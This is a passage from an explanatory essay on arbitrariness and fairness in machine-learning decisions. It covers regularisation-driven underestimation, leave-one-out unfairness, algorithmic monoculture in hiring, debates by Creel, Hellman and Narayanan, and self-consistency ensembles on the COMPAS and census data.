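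Those who look for statistical causes first can accept most of this, since Chen and colleagues already count variance as a source of gaps between groups. But their breakdown explains gaps in error rates, and stability can differ even where error rates match. Ganesh and colleagues imagine an employer choosing between two equally accurate hiring models that treat groups alike on average. The models recommend the same majority candidates but different minority candidates. A minority candidate then has more trouble judging which jobs are worth applying for, or whether the experience one model rewards will still count after the next update. Ganesh and colleagues argue that this unpredictability is a disadvantage in itself and that Canadian courts should recognise it as one.

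### How the cure for overfitting can hurt a group

*Underestimation Bias and Underfitting in Machine Learning* (Cunningham and Delany, 2020) shows how regularisation, which penalises complicated models, can worsen underestimation. A model underestimates an outcome for a group when it predicts that outcome less often than it occurs in the group.

Suppose a model predicts who earns a high salary, and its penalty lets it add a rule only if the rule reduces training mistakes by at least 20. Without a rule, it predicts a lower salary, the more common outcome. In one occupation, 180 of 300 men earn a high salary. Predicting a high salary for all of them corrects 180 mistakes and creates 120, a net reduction of 60, so the model adds the rule. In another occupation, 18 of 30 women earn a high salary. The proportion is the same, but the rule would reduce mistakes by only 6, so the model leaves it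 out and wrongly predicts a lower salary for all 18.

The same penalty would have kept out the lender's rule about three Williams graduates, as intended. But it depends on the number of cases, and a real pattern in a small group can have as few cases as a fluke, so the penalty can exclude that pattern too. The resulting errors all run towards the more common outcome, so they don't cancel out.

Cunningham and Delany compared two models on the census income data, where 11% of women earned more than $50,000. A model with 50 decision trees was 86% accurate, and a simpler one with 5 trees was 85%. Both underestimated the share of women who were high earners. The simpler model did so more, predicting only 6%, which a developer comparing only accuracy could have missed.

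On the COMPAS data, a decision tree limited to 30 end points was more accurate on new cases than one with 1,349, so the usual advice would be to choose the smaller tree. But the smaller tree also underestimated reoffending more, especially for white defendants, 38% of whom reoffended, compared with 46% of all defendants. Underestimation favours white defendants here, because a prediction that someone won't reoffend leads to leniency. It harms a group when the rare outcome is a good one, such as a high salary or a job offer.

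Finally, Cunningham and Delany added an artificial group to two small datasets, of 403 and 440 cases, and trained neural networks with increasing penalties. When the group was equally common among good and bad outcomes, a heavy penalty affected it about as much as everyone else. When it was half as common among good outcomes as among bad ones, the penalty affected it more. So the harm came from combining a heavy penalty with a group that already had few good outcomes. They call these results preliminary.

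A penalty can also help a small group. In *Elastic Representation* (2025), increasing a penalty on how a neural network represents celebrity photographs raised accuracy on the minority group, people with blond hair, above the average. The two results don't contradict each other, because this penalty was designed to weaken misleading clues. But a developer can't know in advance whether a penalty will help or hurt a given group.

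### A label that depends on a stranger's record

A person who complains of a heavier burden or less stable labels has to compare their group with another. Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, describe a complaint that needs no such comparison. Someone in reasonable financial health applies for a car loan, and the decision depends on whether an unrelated person once applied to the same bank and ended up in the training data. Black and Fredrikson consider this unfair because the decision rests on chance rather than a justified criterion.

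Their measure compares a model trained on the full dataset with models trained on the same data minus one person:

leave-one-out unfairness for x = the largest value, over every person i and label k, of |Pr(x gets label k) − Pr(x gets label k when i is left out)|

The probabilities come from random choices in training. If developers hold those choices constant, the result is 1 if removing some single person from the training data changes x's label and 0 otherwise. The average over everyone is then the share of people whose label depends on one record. Because the measure counts only changes in labels, a label that is wrong every time scores 0. The health system's cost model could pass this test and still fail a comparison between groups.

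Leave-one-out unfairness comes from research on algorithmic stability, which studies how much a program's output changes when its input changes slightly. The usual leave-one-out test of stability removes a person from the training data, retrains the model and measures how much the error on that person changes, averaged over everyone. Black and Fredrikson construct an example with three cases where this error never changes, so the training method passes the test perfectly, yet each case's label changes when one of the others is removed. Limiting leave-one-out unfairness for everyone guarantees stability in the usual sense, but the reverse doesn't hold.

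Differential privacy gives a stronger guarantee. It requires that adding or removing one person's record barely changes the chance of any result:

Pr(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result without it) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean more privacy. Subtracting the chance without the record from both sides of the differential privacy inequality shows that leave-one-out unfairness can be at most e^ε − 1 + δ. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, removing one record can change an applicant's chance of approval by at most 10.5 percentage points. If ε is 1, the formula gives a limit of 1.72, which has no effect because a probability can't change by more than 1.

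Private training can still produce arbitrary labels, however, because it adds random noise. An applicant who has a 50% chance of approval whether or not any given record is in the training data faces no leave-one-out unfairness, but their label is still effectively a coin flip. Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training*, found that stronger privacy always increased disagreement between models that differed only in this noise. They tested five real datasets from finance, health care and image classification, and found that the average disagreement could differ between demographic groups.

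### What one missing record changes

Black and Fredrikson trained neural networks on five datasets. For each dataset, they removed one randomly chosen case, retrained the model with the same random seed and recorded whose label changed. They did this for 100 cases (50 for the face-matching data). The table shows the results for some of these models alongside the drop in accuracy from training data to test data, the usual sign of overfitting.

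| Task | Drop in accuracy from training to test | Share whose label changed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 25 points | about 7% |
| High income | 3 points | about 10% |
| High income, adversarial training | none | about 25% |
| Matching faces | 6 points | about 77% |

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the same answer when someone alters a case slightly. In the income data, it removed the drop in accuracy but made labels depend more on single records. More data didn't reliably help either, since a model trained on 60,000 pictures of clothes had about the same share of affected cases as the credit model, which was trained on 800 cases.

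The drop in accuracy doesn't measure this problem because two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. In one face-matching test, 12% of the labels changed between models trained on datasets that differed by one image, while accuracy changed by less than 2%. The 77% in the table is higher because it includes every pair of faces whose label changed in any of the 50 retrainings.

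Some labels changed even though the model had been confident in them. One income model predicted with 87% confidence that a 51-year-old self-employed woman with a degree earned more than $50,000. Black and Fredrikson then removed one person from the training data, a 39-year-old man who worked in services and had left school after the 11th grade, and the retrained model predicted the opposite. Removing him changed 603 predictions, about 2% of the dataset.

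Black and Fredrikson couldn't test every record, so the true shares may be higher. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains that a full test requires one retraining per record, and many more if training is random, because a label may then change for reasons unrelated to the missing record. They also found that changing only the random seed flipped labels about as often as removing a person did. The complaint therefore applies to any arbitrary label, whether it depends on a stranger's record or on the random seed.

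### Unavoidable error and fair lotteries

One reply is that some arbitrariness is unavoidable. Even the best model is wrong about some people, and George and colleagues argue that some instability will remain too, because the data record only one outcome for a borrower who might have repaid or defaulted. They estimated how much the risk scores of 13 million American home loans would change if chance had produced other outcomes. The typical change was less than one percentage point for 98% of the loans, but about 15 points for the least stable. Borrowers who had fallen behind on payments were more likely to have unstable scores.

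How much of this is unavoidable depends on the model, though. Black and Fredrikson repeated their tests with linear models, which can only draw a straight boundary between labels. The linear models were 74.5% accurate on the credit data, compared with 75.0% for the neural network, and 84.0% accurate on the income data, compared with 84.2%. Far fewer of their labels depended on one record, and most of those belonged to people close to the threshold. On brain recordings of seizures, however, the linear model was 81% accurate and the neural network was 97% accurate.

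*Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) describes a similar trade-off and suggests that simpler models may suit uses such as routine screening, where consistency matters a lot. But Cunningham and Delany showed that simpler models can underestimate rare outcomes in a disadvantaged group, so choosing a simpler model to give individuals steadier labels may harm that group.

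Another reply is that a decision can be arbitrary and still fair. Some philosophers recommend dividing scarce goods by lottery, and governments have chosen soldiers and jurors by lot. But a lottery is fair only if people run it properly. According to *Randomization and Fair Judgment in Law and Science* (2020), analysts found that one American draft lottery had favoured dates late in the year, because officials had put those balls into the urn last. Arbitrary labels have worse defects as lotteries, since one applicant may have a 90% chance of approval and another 50%, and neither they nor the lender knows the odds. Also, a false accusation isn't a scarce good that an agency has to share out.

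The harm also depends on whether people get another chance. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) notes that job seekers usually apply to several employers, so an arbitrary rejection by one may do them little harm. Creel and Hellman's objection concerns the case where every employer uses the same model.

The public seems unconvinced by lotteries. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2024) asked people what should happen when two equally good models disagree about someone. People preferred to let a human expert decide. They disliked using just one of the models, and choosing at random was the least popular answer. They thought the disagreement could make outcomes unfair but still accepted the use of a model. A survey can't settle whether a lottery is fair, but an agency that defends its labels as a lottery should expect objections.

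Singh and Castillo propose that prisons instead give each person the lowest risk score that any of the equally good models produces. They argue that the accused should have the benefit of the doubt, and that prisoners can't contest a score by pointing to rival models they never see. Compared with a single model, this lowered the false positive rate from 43% to 28% and raised the false negative rate from 17% to 31%. The approach suits accusations, where an agency can spare everyone the models disagree about. A college with 500 places can't admit every applicant that some model would accept, so it needs another way to choose among them.

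## The case that neither framing is enough

Searching for causes and comparing groups both assume that the woman the lender wrongly refuses has a complaint against it. Creel and Hellman argue instead that a lender with an overfitted model makes a mistake about her but does not wrong her, and that the wrong begins when lender after lender makes the same mistake. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that studying a model's errors, whether by cause or by group, misses most of what can be unjust about a decision.

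### One mistaken refusal

Creel and Hellman call a decision arbitrary when it is a poor means to the decision-maker's own ends. They reach this definition by considering what a rejected loan applicant might mean by "arbitrary". She may mean that she could not have predicted the decision, but a lender doesn't owe her predictability unless it has promised her something. She may mean that no rule governed it, but a classifier is a rule. Most plausibly, she means that the lender had no good reason for it. If she means a reason that serves the public's interests or her own, she is assuming that the lender has a duty to serve them, and the wrong would be the breach of that duty, not the arbitrariness. That leaves reasons that serve the lender's own interests.

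This differs from an arbitrary label, which depends on chance differences in training. A lender that picks either of two equally accurate models serves its own goals as well as it can, even if the models disagree about an applicant.

Creel and Hellman then narrow the complaint. Every method makes mistakes, so one wrong refusal doesn't show that the lender chose badly. The applicant has to show that another available method would have served the lender better overall, and that the lender had evidence of this, because it makes no sense to demand that people act against their evidence. Their example fits this last condition badly. They call the rule against Williams graduates arbitrary because it doesn't serve the lender's interests, but with only three graduates in the records, the lender might never have learned from ordinary tests that the rule was bad.

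Even if she can show all of this, her complaint amounts to saying that the lender owes it to her to pursue its own profits efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no basis for such a duty. A bakery that closes on its busiest day is foolish, but it doesn't wrong its customers. Creel and Hellman give the same answer to an applicant who says that lenders should treat like cases alike. People are alike only with respect to some purpose, so a lender that refuses one of two equally safe borrowers is again just pursuing its purpose inefficiently.

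The argument is weakest on other people's interests. Creel and Hellman accept that a lender should consider the interests of the people its decisions affect. A critic can say that this includes checking a rule before using it to refuse people, at least when checking is cheap. Creel and Hellman could answer that this is a duty of care towards applicants, unrelated to efficiency. That answer would save their definition of arbitrariness but give the Williams graduate a complaint after all.

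They allow exceptions, but in each one something other than arbitrariness explains the wrong. An employer that promises to use certain criteria, or invites applicants to rely on them, may wrong an applicant by using others. Criminal justice carries duties of accuracy because so much is at stake for the person. And an employer that rejects someone because of her race wrongs her even if doing so is profitable.

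### A claimant with only one agency

Creel and Hellman concentrate on employers and lenders but say that their argument extends to other fields. A benefits agency is a hard case for that argument. A lender pursues its own aims, so nobody else can insist that it pursue them well. The agency spends public money on aims set by law, and a claimant who meets the conditions has a right to be paid. If an overfitted model leads the agency to stop her payments, the agency has withheld money it owes her, even if hers is the only such case.

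Their reasoning allows for this, since they say that when a decision-maker has a duty to serve others, the wrong lies in breaking that duty. So their definition of arbitrariness still holds here, but their conclusion that an isolated error wrongs nobody does not apply to the agency. A false accusation of fraud is also close to the criminal cases they exempt.

The claimant is also worse off than the borrower because a refused borrower can try another lender, while only one agency pays the claimant's benefit. Creel and Hellman are mainly concerned with models that dominate a whole sector, as a public agency's model does from its first day.

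### The same mistake everywhere

An arbitrary hiring rule does limited harm when only one private employer uses it. Creel and Hellman imagine one hiring manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces and another who hires only people who enjoy puns. Someone who fails with one manager can succeed with the next. If a single classifier replaces a thousand such managers and has learned to reject Williams graduates, it rejects them for every job those managers would have filled.

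Being shut out of work or credit altogether is a serious harm on many moral theories, and Creel and Hellman say that anyone who causes it needs a justification. The harm is worse when more of the sector uses the model and when the sector matters more to people's lives. There is no justification when the model relies on a fluke. When it picks good workers, the employers' interests provide some justification, though Creel and Hellman doubt that this is always enough.

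Group metrics can miss this harm. Suppose 20 employers each wrongly reject 5% of qualified applicants, with the same rate for men and women. If their errors are independent, almost no qualified applicant is rejected by all 20. If they share one model, all 20 reject the same 5% of qualified men and the same 5% of qualified women. Each employer has the same false negative rates in both cases, and those rates satisfy equalized odds for qualified applicants.

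Creel and Hellman would like governments to stop one company's algorithms from dominating a sector, but they don't expect this to be enough, because rival companies may train on the same data. They cite a finding that medical deep learning in the United States relied disproportionately on patient data from California, Massachusetts and New York.

### Evidence of shared rejections

When they published the argument in 2022, they had little direct evidence that people were failing repeatedly. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, including Creel, have since followed applicants from one employer to another in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026). Their data cover 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers, and come from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish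 at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database.

The models rejected 10% of people who applied for four positions from all four, and 4% of those who applied for ten from all ten. On average, the models turned down 41.8% of applications. If that rate applied to every position and the decisions were independent, about 3% of people would be rejected all four times and about 0.02% all ten times. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline, built from each position's own rejection rate, and found more repeated rejection than that baseline predicted, no matter how many positions people applied for.

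For comparison, consider an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented job applications to 108 large American companies. In a reanalysis of that data, the number of applicants who heard back from no company was about what we would expect if each company had decided independently.

Applicants are rejected repeatedly partly because pymetrics reuses their game results for 330 days, so someone who plays badly once is judged on those results by every employer they apply to through the company during that time. But Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job, so they can't say how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes. When pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 models, even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. The team estimated that people would need to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected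 everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

Employers now also screen applicants with large language models, and buying models from different companies may not make the errors much more varied. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

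Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each chose a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had picked applicants independently. That comparison overstates the problem, because all the firms had the same job description, and good recruiters filling the same vacancy should largely agree.

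In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) studied ten language models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. Each model chose between two invented candidates for a job. Post-training made the models better at judging qualifications, and the share of candidates whom all ten rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Much of that rise could be an improvement, because ten perfect judges choosing between two people would all reject the weaker one.

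But improvement can't explain the differences between groups. Bone and colleagues made eight versions of each profile, which differed only in a name and a graduation date that suggested the candidate's race, sex and age. After post-training, the share rejected by all ten models ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% depending on the version, mainly because the models had become less favourable to older candidates. In one family of models where the team could examine each stage of post-training, the stage that increased the age bias also most improved the models' judgement of qualifications.

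### Does sharing a model leave more people out?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that the number of jobs determines how many people go without one. Suppose two firms each have one job and use the same algorithm, which ranks Ann first, Ben second and Cal third. The first firm hires Ann, and the second hires Ben even though the first passed him over. If the firms use different algorithms, Ann or Ben may go without a job instead of Cal, but one of the three still will.

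Hedden and Raghavan also question whether a shared algorithm is more likely to exclude a whole group. It would exclude the group if it ranked every member last. But when firms use different algorithms, a candidate whom every firm ranks second can also be left jobless if each firm has a different favourite. Which arrangement is riskier for a group depends on how biased the available algorithms are, and Hedden and Raghavan don't think using different algorithms is generally safer.

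This reply is strong for jobs but weaker for loans, because lenders can refuse everyone below a threshold without passing the money to someone else. Hedden and Raghavan accept that when each firm takes everyone above a fixed score, a person is more likely to succeed if the firms use different algorithms. They answer that, for jobs, this assumes extra vacancies. But more accurate lenders could make more loans, and the number of false fraud accusations isn't fixed either.

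The reply also concerns how many people lose out, but Creel and Hellman care about whether the losers were unqualified. Hedden and Raghavan partly agree with the critics on that point. They discuss a model by Peng and Garg in which firms use independent, equally accurate algorithms. As the number of firms grows, the probability that only the best candidates get jobs approaches 1, because one firm's error about a good candidate matters less when many others assess her separately. A single algorithm that averaged the firms' algorithms could do as well, but Hedden and Raghavan aren't sure that anyone could build one in practice.

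*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on how much total welfare a hiring market can lose this way and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave. A small total loss could still fall on the same few people.

### Choosing among models at random

Creel and Hellman propose to stop a model's mistakes from falling on the same people every time. They don't try to find and correct the individual mistakes, because a classifier that could identify them wouldn't have made them. If ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified, one model might find all ten except Juan, and another all ten except Alice. The models are equally accurate, but if every employer uses the first, Juan never reaches a shortlist. Creel and Hellman suggest that employers keep a set of roughly equally good models and pick one at random for each decision. An employer loses little accuracy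 this way, and both Juan and Alice get a chance.

Picking a model at random for each decision helps when a person needs only one success, but it can do harm when a single flag is enough to stop someone's income. Suppose one model in five would shortlist a certain job candidate. If 12 employers each pick a model at random, she has a 93% chance of reaching at least one shortlist. Now suppose a benefits agency checks a claimant every month for a year, picking a model at random each time, and one model in five would wrongly flag him. He has a 93% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. If the agency had picked one model at random and kept it, his chance would have been 20%, though he might then have been flagged every month.

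In the survey by Meyer and colleagues, random choice was the least popular way to settle disagreements between models. They first asked 199 people to rate possible tasks by how much was at stake and how uncertain the right answer was. They chose eight of these tasks, including detecting tumours, selecting people for tax audits and upgrading airline passengers. They then recruited American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed 358 responses.

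Each participant learned about predictive multiplicity, answered a comprehension question about it, and rated the fairness of a model for one task. Participants then learned that a second model agreed with human experts just as often but sometimes disagreed with the first, and they rated the original model again. Finally, they chose between pairs of methods for handling the disagreements.

Overall, fairness ratings barely moved. On a scale from −3 to 3, ratings of the model's outcomes fell by 0.12, while ratings of whether it was appropriate to use the model rose by 0.13. Meyer and colleagues had expected a drop, and they consider whether Creel and Hellman are right that only repeated arbitrariness is unfair. The evidence for this view is weak because the scenarios were hypothetical, the idea is hard to grasp, and nobody told participants whether their own label would change.

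Their preferences among methods were much clearer. They picked a human expert in 80% of the pairs that included one, and random choice in 28% of the pairs that included it. Meyer and colleagues conclude that people see developers' usual practice of picking one good model without exploring the others as unfair, and that developers should have to justify how they handle disagreements.

This is awkward for Creel and Hellman, because their remedy did worse than the practice it would replace. Meyer and colleagues point out that someone who meets a model only once faces much the same uncertainty whether or not the model is fixed. They suggest that participants may have been imagining repeated encounters, or may have felt that a fixed model is more predictable and accountable.

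### A risk tool with no racial gap

Narayanan also wants people to have someone to turn to, but his reasons don't depend on models disagreeing. He co-wrote the textbook on fairness in machine learning, and he wrote the essay after losing faith in much of the field. He asks whether it would be just for courts to use COMPAS if ProPublica had found no difference between its error rates for Black and white defendants.

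Some objections would remain. Jailing defendants before trial because of a predicted risk punishes them for something they haven't done, and people have long argued about whether a state may do this to anyone. Defendants may be unable to understand or challenge their scores. Detention also burdens defendants' neighbourhoods. Without trying to settle these disputes, Narayanan argues that comparing groups shows only how a court treats defendants relative to each other, and a court could treat them all equally badly.

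He sees the same problem in hiring. Companies that sell screening software advertise that it has passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let independent researchers test whether it predicts job performance. The few outside tests have been discouraging. In one, a video tool scored an applicant higher when reporters added a bookshelf to the background. He has called such products elaborate random number generators, and a random number generator would easily pass a bias audit because it selects every group at the same rate. He thinks the products still do harm, because they make people perform for a machine to get work. Employers also use them mostly for low-paid jobs, and an audit of a single product can't detect that inequality.

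The pymetrics study partly supports Narayanan, because although it was independent, it had no evidence about whether the games predict who will do a job well. But it also shows that comparing groups can be useful when researchers do it properly. The company's own analysis combined all positions and found no racial difference large enough to prompt scrutiny under American guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately and found that 10.6% of them had a difference that large to the disadvantage of Black applicants. Narayanan himself regards gaps in error rates as useful warning signs. He credits public pressure over such gaps with some changes, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a résumé screener that was biased against women.

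His argument counts equally against an analysis that considers only noise, model bias and variance, because that analysis measures error against a recorded outcome. The pymetrics models learned to recognise people who resemble current employees, and a model could do that almost perfectly without identifying good workers.

The effect of a score also depends on how people use it. After Kentucky introduced risk scores for defendants awaiting trial, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did, not because of the scores themselves. Within any one county, the two groups gained about equally. Auditing the scores alone or retraining the model would not have revealed this.

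The threshold for detention raises a similar difficulty. Narayanan describes a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending various lengths of time in jail. They concluded from the answers that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and that no existing tool can identify people that dangerous. If they are right, a court could make its tool more stable and equalize its error rates and still have no good reason to detain the people the tool flags.

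Some disparities involve no wrong labels. In 2016, Amazon offered free same-day delivery only in some areas, and journalists found that these areas covered less than half as large a share of Black residents as of white ones. Amazon said it had chosen the areas based on cost and efficiency. Narayanan thinks the choice was unjust because it carried forward the effects of past discrimination, but he doesn't think a fairness metric can determine how much of those effects a company must correct. He would leave that question to public debate.

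Narayanan wants people to get an explanation of individual decisions, a chance to correct false information, and an appeal. He notes that automated systems for detecting welfare fraud have often accused people on the basis of flawed data and given them no way to appeal. Agencies and vendors resist these protections because they require staff, and saving on staff is a main reason for automating. Narayanan has repeatedly seen vendors promise full automation and then, after errors come to light, point to fine print requiring a person to make the final decision. He would like future systems to explain their decisions, handle simple appeals and pass unusual cases to a person. In 2025 he thought such systems were still some way off, and he advised agencies to use predictions only to support human officials.

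An appeal helps only if the person who hears it can recognise a mistake. When a claimant's label comes from overfitting, every fact in her file may be true, because the fault lies in the pattern that the model learned. An official who reviews her case would need to know how the model reached its label, or have other evidence about her. Officials sometimes do have such evidence. In one study that Narayanan cites, 10% of judges made better predictions than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they had information that was not available to it, but the other 90% did no better than the algorithm.

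## Would the person be labelled wrongly again after retraining?

An official hearing an appeal could first ask whether the label resulted from chance in one training run. Suppose a lender trained its model once, on the borrowers it happened to have, and the model wrongly refused a woman a loan. If most models trained on other samples of borrowers would have approved her, then more data or a vote among several models would probably have prevented the error. If nearly all of them would also have refused her, neither remedy will help, and the lender has to look for another cause.

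Both sides of the argument need to know whether the error would recur after retraining. Chen and colleagues would use the answer to decide whether more data is worth paying for, and Ganesh and colleagues count an unstable label as a burden in itself.

### Retraining a hundred times and counting the votes

Ideally, developers would train each new model on a fresh sample of past cases. In practice, they usually have only one dataset, so they resample it to approximate fresh samples. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) sets out a procedure for this.

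1. Set aside 20% to 30% of the cases as a test set, and never train on them.
2. From the remaining n cases, draw n at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. The new training set will include some cases several times and miss about 37% of them.
3. Train a model on this set and record its label for every person in the test set.
4. Repeat the second and third steps about 100 times. Cooper and colleagues usually trained 101 models.
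5. For each person, count the models that gave one label (B₀) and the models that gave the other (B₁), and write B for the total. Then compute:

self-consistency = 1 − 2·B₀·B₁ / (B(B − 1))

There are B(B − 1) ordered pairs of different models, and the two models disagree in 2·B₀·B₁ of them. So the formula gives the share of pairs that agree. With 101 models, it gives the following values.

| Votes | Calculation | Self-consistency |
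|---|---|---|
| 50 to 51 | 1 − 5,100/10,100 | 0.495 |
| 10 to 91 | 1 − 1,820/10,100 | 0.82 |
| 0 to 101 | 1 − 0/10,100 | 1 |

The lowest possible value is about one half, because two models that each flip a coin will still agree half the time.

Self-consistency is related to variance as Chen and colleagues define it. Whether 30% or 70% of the retrained models refuse an applicant, the variance is 0.3 and the self-consistency is 1 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.58. Neither number depends on which label is correct, so a developer can compute both without trusting the recorded outcomes.

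Cooper and colleagues prefer not to measure variance from the typical label, because when the models are almost evenly split, that label also depends on chance. If 51 of 101 models flag someone, training two more could reverse the majority.

### How many labels are accidents

Cooper and colleagues ran this test on datasets commonly used to study fairness. The smallest had 690 German credit applicants and the largest had 576,978 mortgage applications from Texas. The others included 30,162 people from the census income data, 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, and 6,167 defendants from the Broward County records that ProPublica collected. Cooper and colleagues trained their own models to predict which defendants would reoffend within two years.

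With random forests, about half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning that at least 19 of the 101 models gave a different label from the majority. Nearly a quarter of all defendants were close to 0.5. For those people, a model trained on a different sample was about as likely to give one label as the other.

Cooper and colleagues then built an ensemble, a group of models that vote and can abstain. It gives a person the majority label if self-consistency is at least 0.75, which allows up to 14 dissenters among 101 models. Otherwise it gives no label and leaves the decision to another process, such as a human reviewer. Abstaining reduces error among the people who get a label, because when the votes split evenly, about half of the models are wrong whatever the correct label is. On the census data, a single random forest mislabelled about 17% of people. The ensemble mislabelled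 about 8% of the people it labelled, and the error among those it left unlabelled was close to 40%.

The type of model made a large difference. This table shows the results for non-white defendants. The results for white defendants were within about two points of these. The last row is the share of people who got a label multiplied by the error among them.

| | Logistic regression | Random forest | Decision tree |
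|---|---|---|---|
| Error of an average single model | 33% | 37% | 39% |
| Defendants left without a label | 23% | 54% | 62% |
| Error among the rest | 28% | 23% | 24% |
| Stable wrong labels per 100 defendants | 21 | 11 | 9 |

Logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a person to produce a risk score, mislabelled 33 of every 100 defendants. For about 21 of those 33, at least 87 of the 101 models agreed on the wrong label, so around two-thirds of its wrong labels would probably come back after retraining. For a single decision tree, the share is less than a quarter. Whether a defendant's wrong label was an accident may therefore depend on which type of model the court uses.

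The census data also showed a systematic difference between the sexes, with the random forest ensemble abstaining on 28.4% of men and 11.2% of women. This is probably because few women in those data earned more than $50,000, so most models confidently predicted a low income for nearly all of them. Cooper and colleagues rarely saw differences this large elsewhere, but the studies by Ganesh and colleagues showed that predictions can also be less stable for disadvantaged groups.

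An ensemble that gives no label to half of the defendants may be useless to a court. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried a second version, in which each of the 101 votes is the majority vote of 51 models. With random forests on the defendants' records, this version left only about 11% of people unlabelled, but the error rate among labelled non-white defendants rose from 23% to 32%.

This second version is stable partly because it hides close votes. Suppose 60% of individual models would flag a man. His self-consistency is 0.52, so the simpler ensemble abstains. But if the models' votes are independent, a majority vote among 51 models will flag him about 93% of the time. That gives a self-consistency of 0.87, so the second version flags him. His label is now repeatable, even though only 60% of individual models support it. Cooper and colleagues make the same objection to other researchers'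 ensembles, which can reliably give a label that only a slim majority of models supports.

### Are the benchmarks close to fair?

Cooper and colleagues claim that most of these datasets are close to fair once developers account for arbitrariness, even without a fairness method. Using ensembles of logistic regressions on the defendants' records, they reported that false positive rates for white and non-white defendants differed by only 1.8 to 3 percentage points. They say researchers often report much larger gaps because they usually train only a handful of models, and individual models' error rates on each group vary widely, so a gap in one model may be due to chance.

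This is a strong criticism of experiments on small datasets. A researcher who trains three models on 690 credit applicants, finds a gap and then reports a method that removes it may have measured only variance. But the further claim that the datasets are close to fair has much less support than it appears to have.

Cooper and colleagues define error rates in the usual way, but their published results give false positives and false negatives as shares of the whole group. The two figures add up to the total error, which the usual rates could not do.

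We can calculate the usual error rates from the same results. On average, a logistic regression flagged 45.3% of non-white defendants. It wrongly flagged 14.7% of these defendants, and another 18.3% were reoffenders it missed. So 45.3 − 14.7 + 18.3 = 48.9% of the group reoffended and 51.1% did not, which makes the false positive rate 14.7/51.1, or 29%.

| Logistic regression, average single model | Non-white | White | Difference |
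|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group (published) | 14.7% | 12.6% | 2.1 points |
| False positive rate | 29% | 21% | 8 points |
| Missed reoffenders as a share of the whole group (published) | 18.3% | 20.7% | 2.4 points |
| False negative rate | 37% | 53% | 16 points |

The same correction can reverse a gap. In the published census results, the reported figure for high earners missed by random forests is higher for men (11.6%) than for women (5.3%). Converted to false negative rates, the figures are 37% for men and 46% for women, close to the 39% and 45% that Chen and colleagues measured on the same data.

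The correction also matters for the large datasets, where variance is a poor explanation for gaps in error rates. On the Texas mortgage applications, logistic regression models predicted refusal, on average, for 17% of the Hispanic applicants whom lenders had approved and for 10% of the other approved applicants. Labels were unstable enough for the ensemble to abstain for only about 1% of applicants, so variance can't account for much of the gap. In the same data, both error rates differed by about a percentage point at most between white and non-white applicants. So some of the benchmarks are close to fair, but variance doesn't account for the gaps in the others.

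Abstention causes another problem, because the ensemble's error rates cover only the people it labels. On the defendants' records, the simpler ensemble of logistic regressions left out 23% of non-white defendants. Among the people it did label, the corrected gaps were 9 points in false positives and 21 points in false negatives, slightly larger than for an average single model. Whoever decides the remaining cases may also treat the groups differently, and the ensemble's error rates would not include those decisions.

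Averaging across models also hides gaps that people experience. Suppose half of a lender's possible models wrongly refuse women six percentage points more often than men, and the other half do the reverse. The average gap is zero, but the lender will use one model, so its applicants will face a six-point gap. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that no individual model may achieve the small average gap they report. They recommend using the ensemble itself, which does produce its own gap reliably. That works for developers who take the advice, but it doesn't help a person whom a single model has refused.

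Cooper and colleagues cite ProPublica's analysis as a notable example of the larger gaps reported in the literature, but both sets of figures can be right because they measure different things. ProPublica calculated error rates for scores that a commercial tool had already given to people. Cooper and colleagues' figures are for new models trained on those people's records, and they compare white defendants with everyone else.

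After the correction, the new models' false negative rates don't look very different from those of COMPAS, which were 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants. The gap in false positive rates is smaller, at 8 points instead of 22. Testing whether COMPAS itself would have given the same defendants the same scores after retraining would require the vendor's training data and method, but ProPublica had only the scores.

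### Seventy-eight models that mostly agree

Singh and Castillo also predicted reoffending, but all 78 of their models made the same prediction for nearly 70% of the Catalan prisoners. On the Broward County data, the predictions of Cooper and colleagues' random forests were split almost evenly for nearly a quarter of defendants. Several differences between the studies probably explain the different results.

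Singh and Castillo trained all their models on the same 10,135 releases, in ten runs of one optimisation program with a different random seed for each run. Cooper and colleagues instead changed the training data every time and fixed most other sources of randomness.

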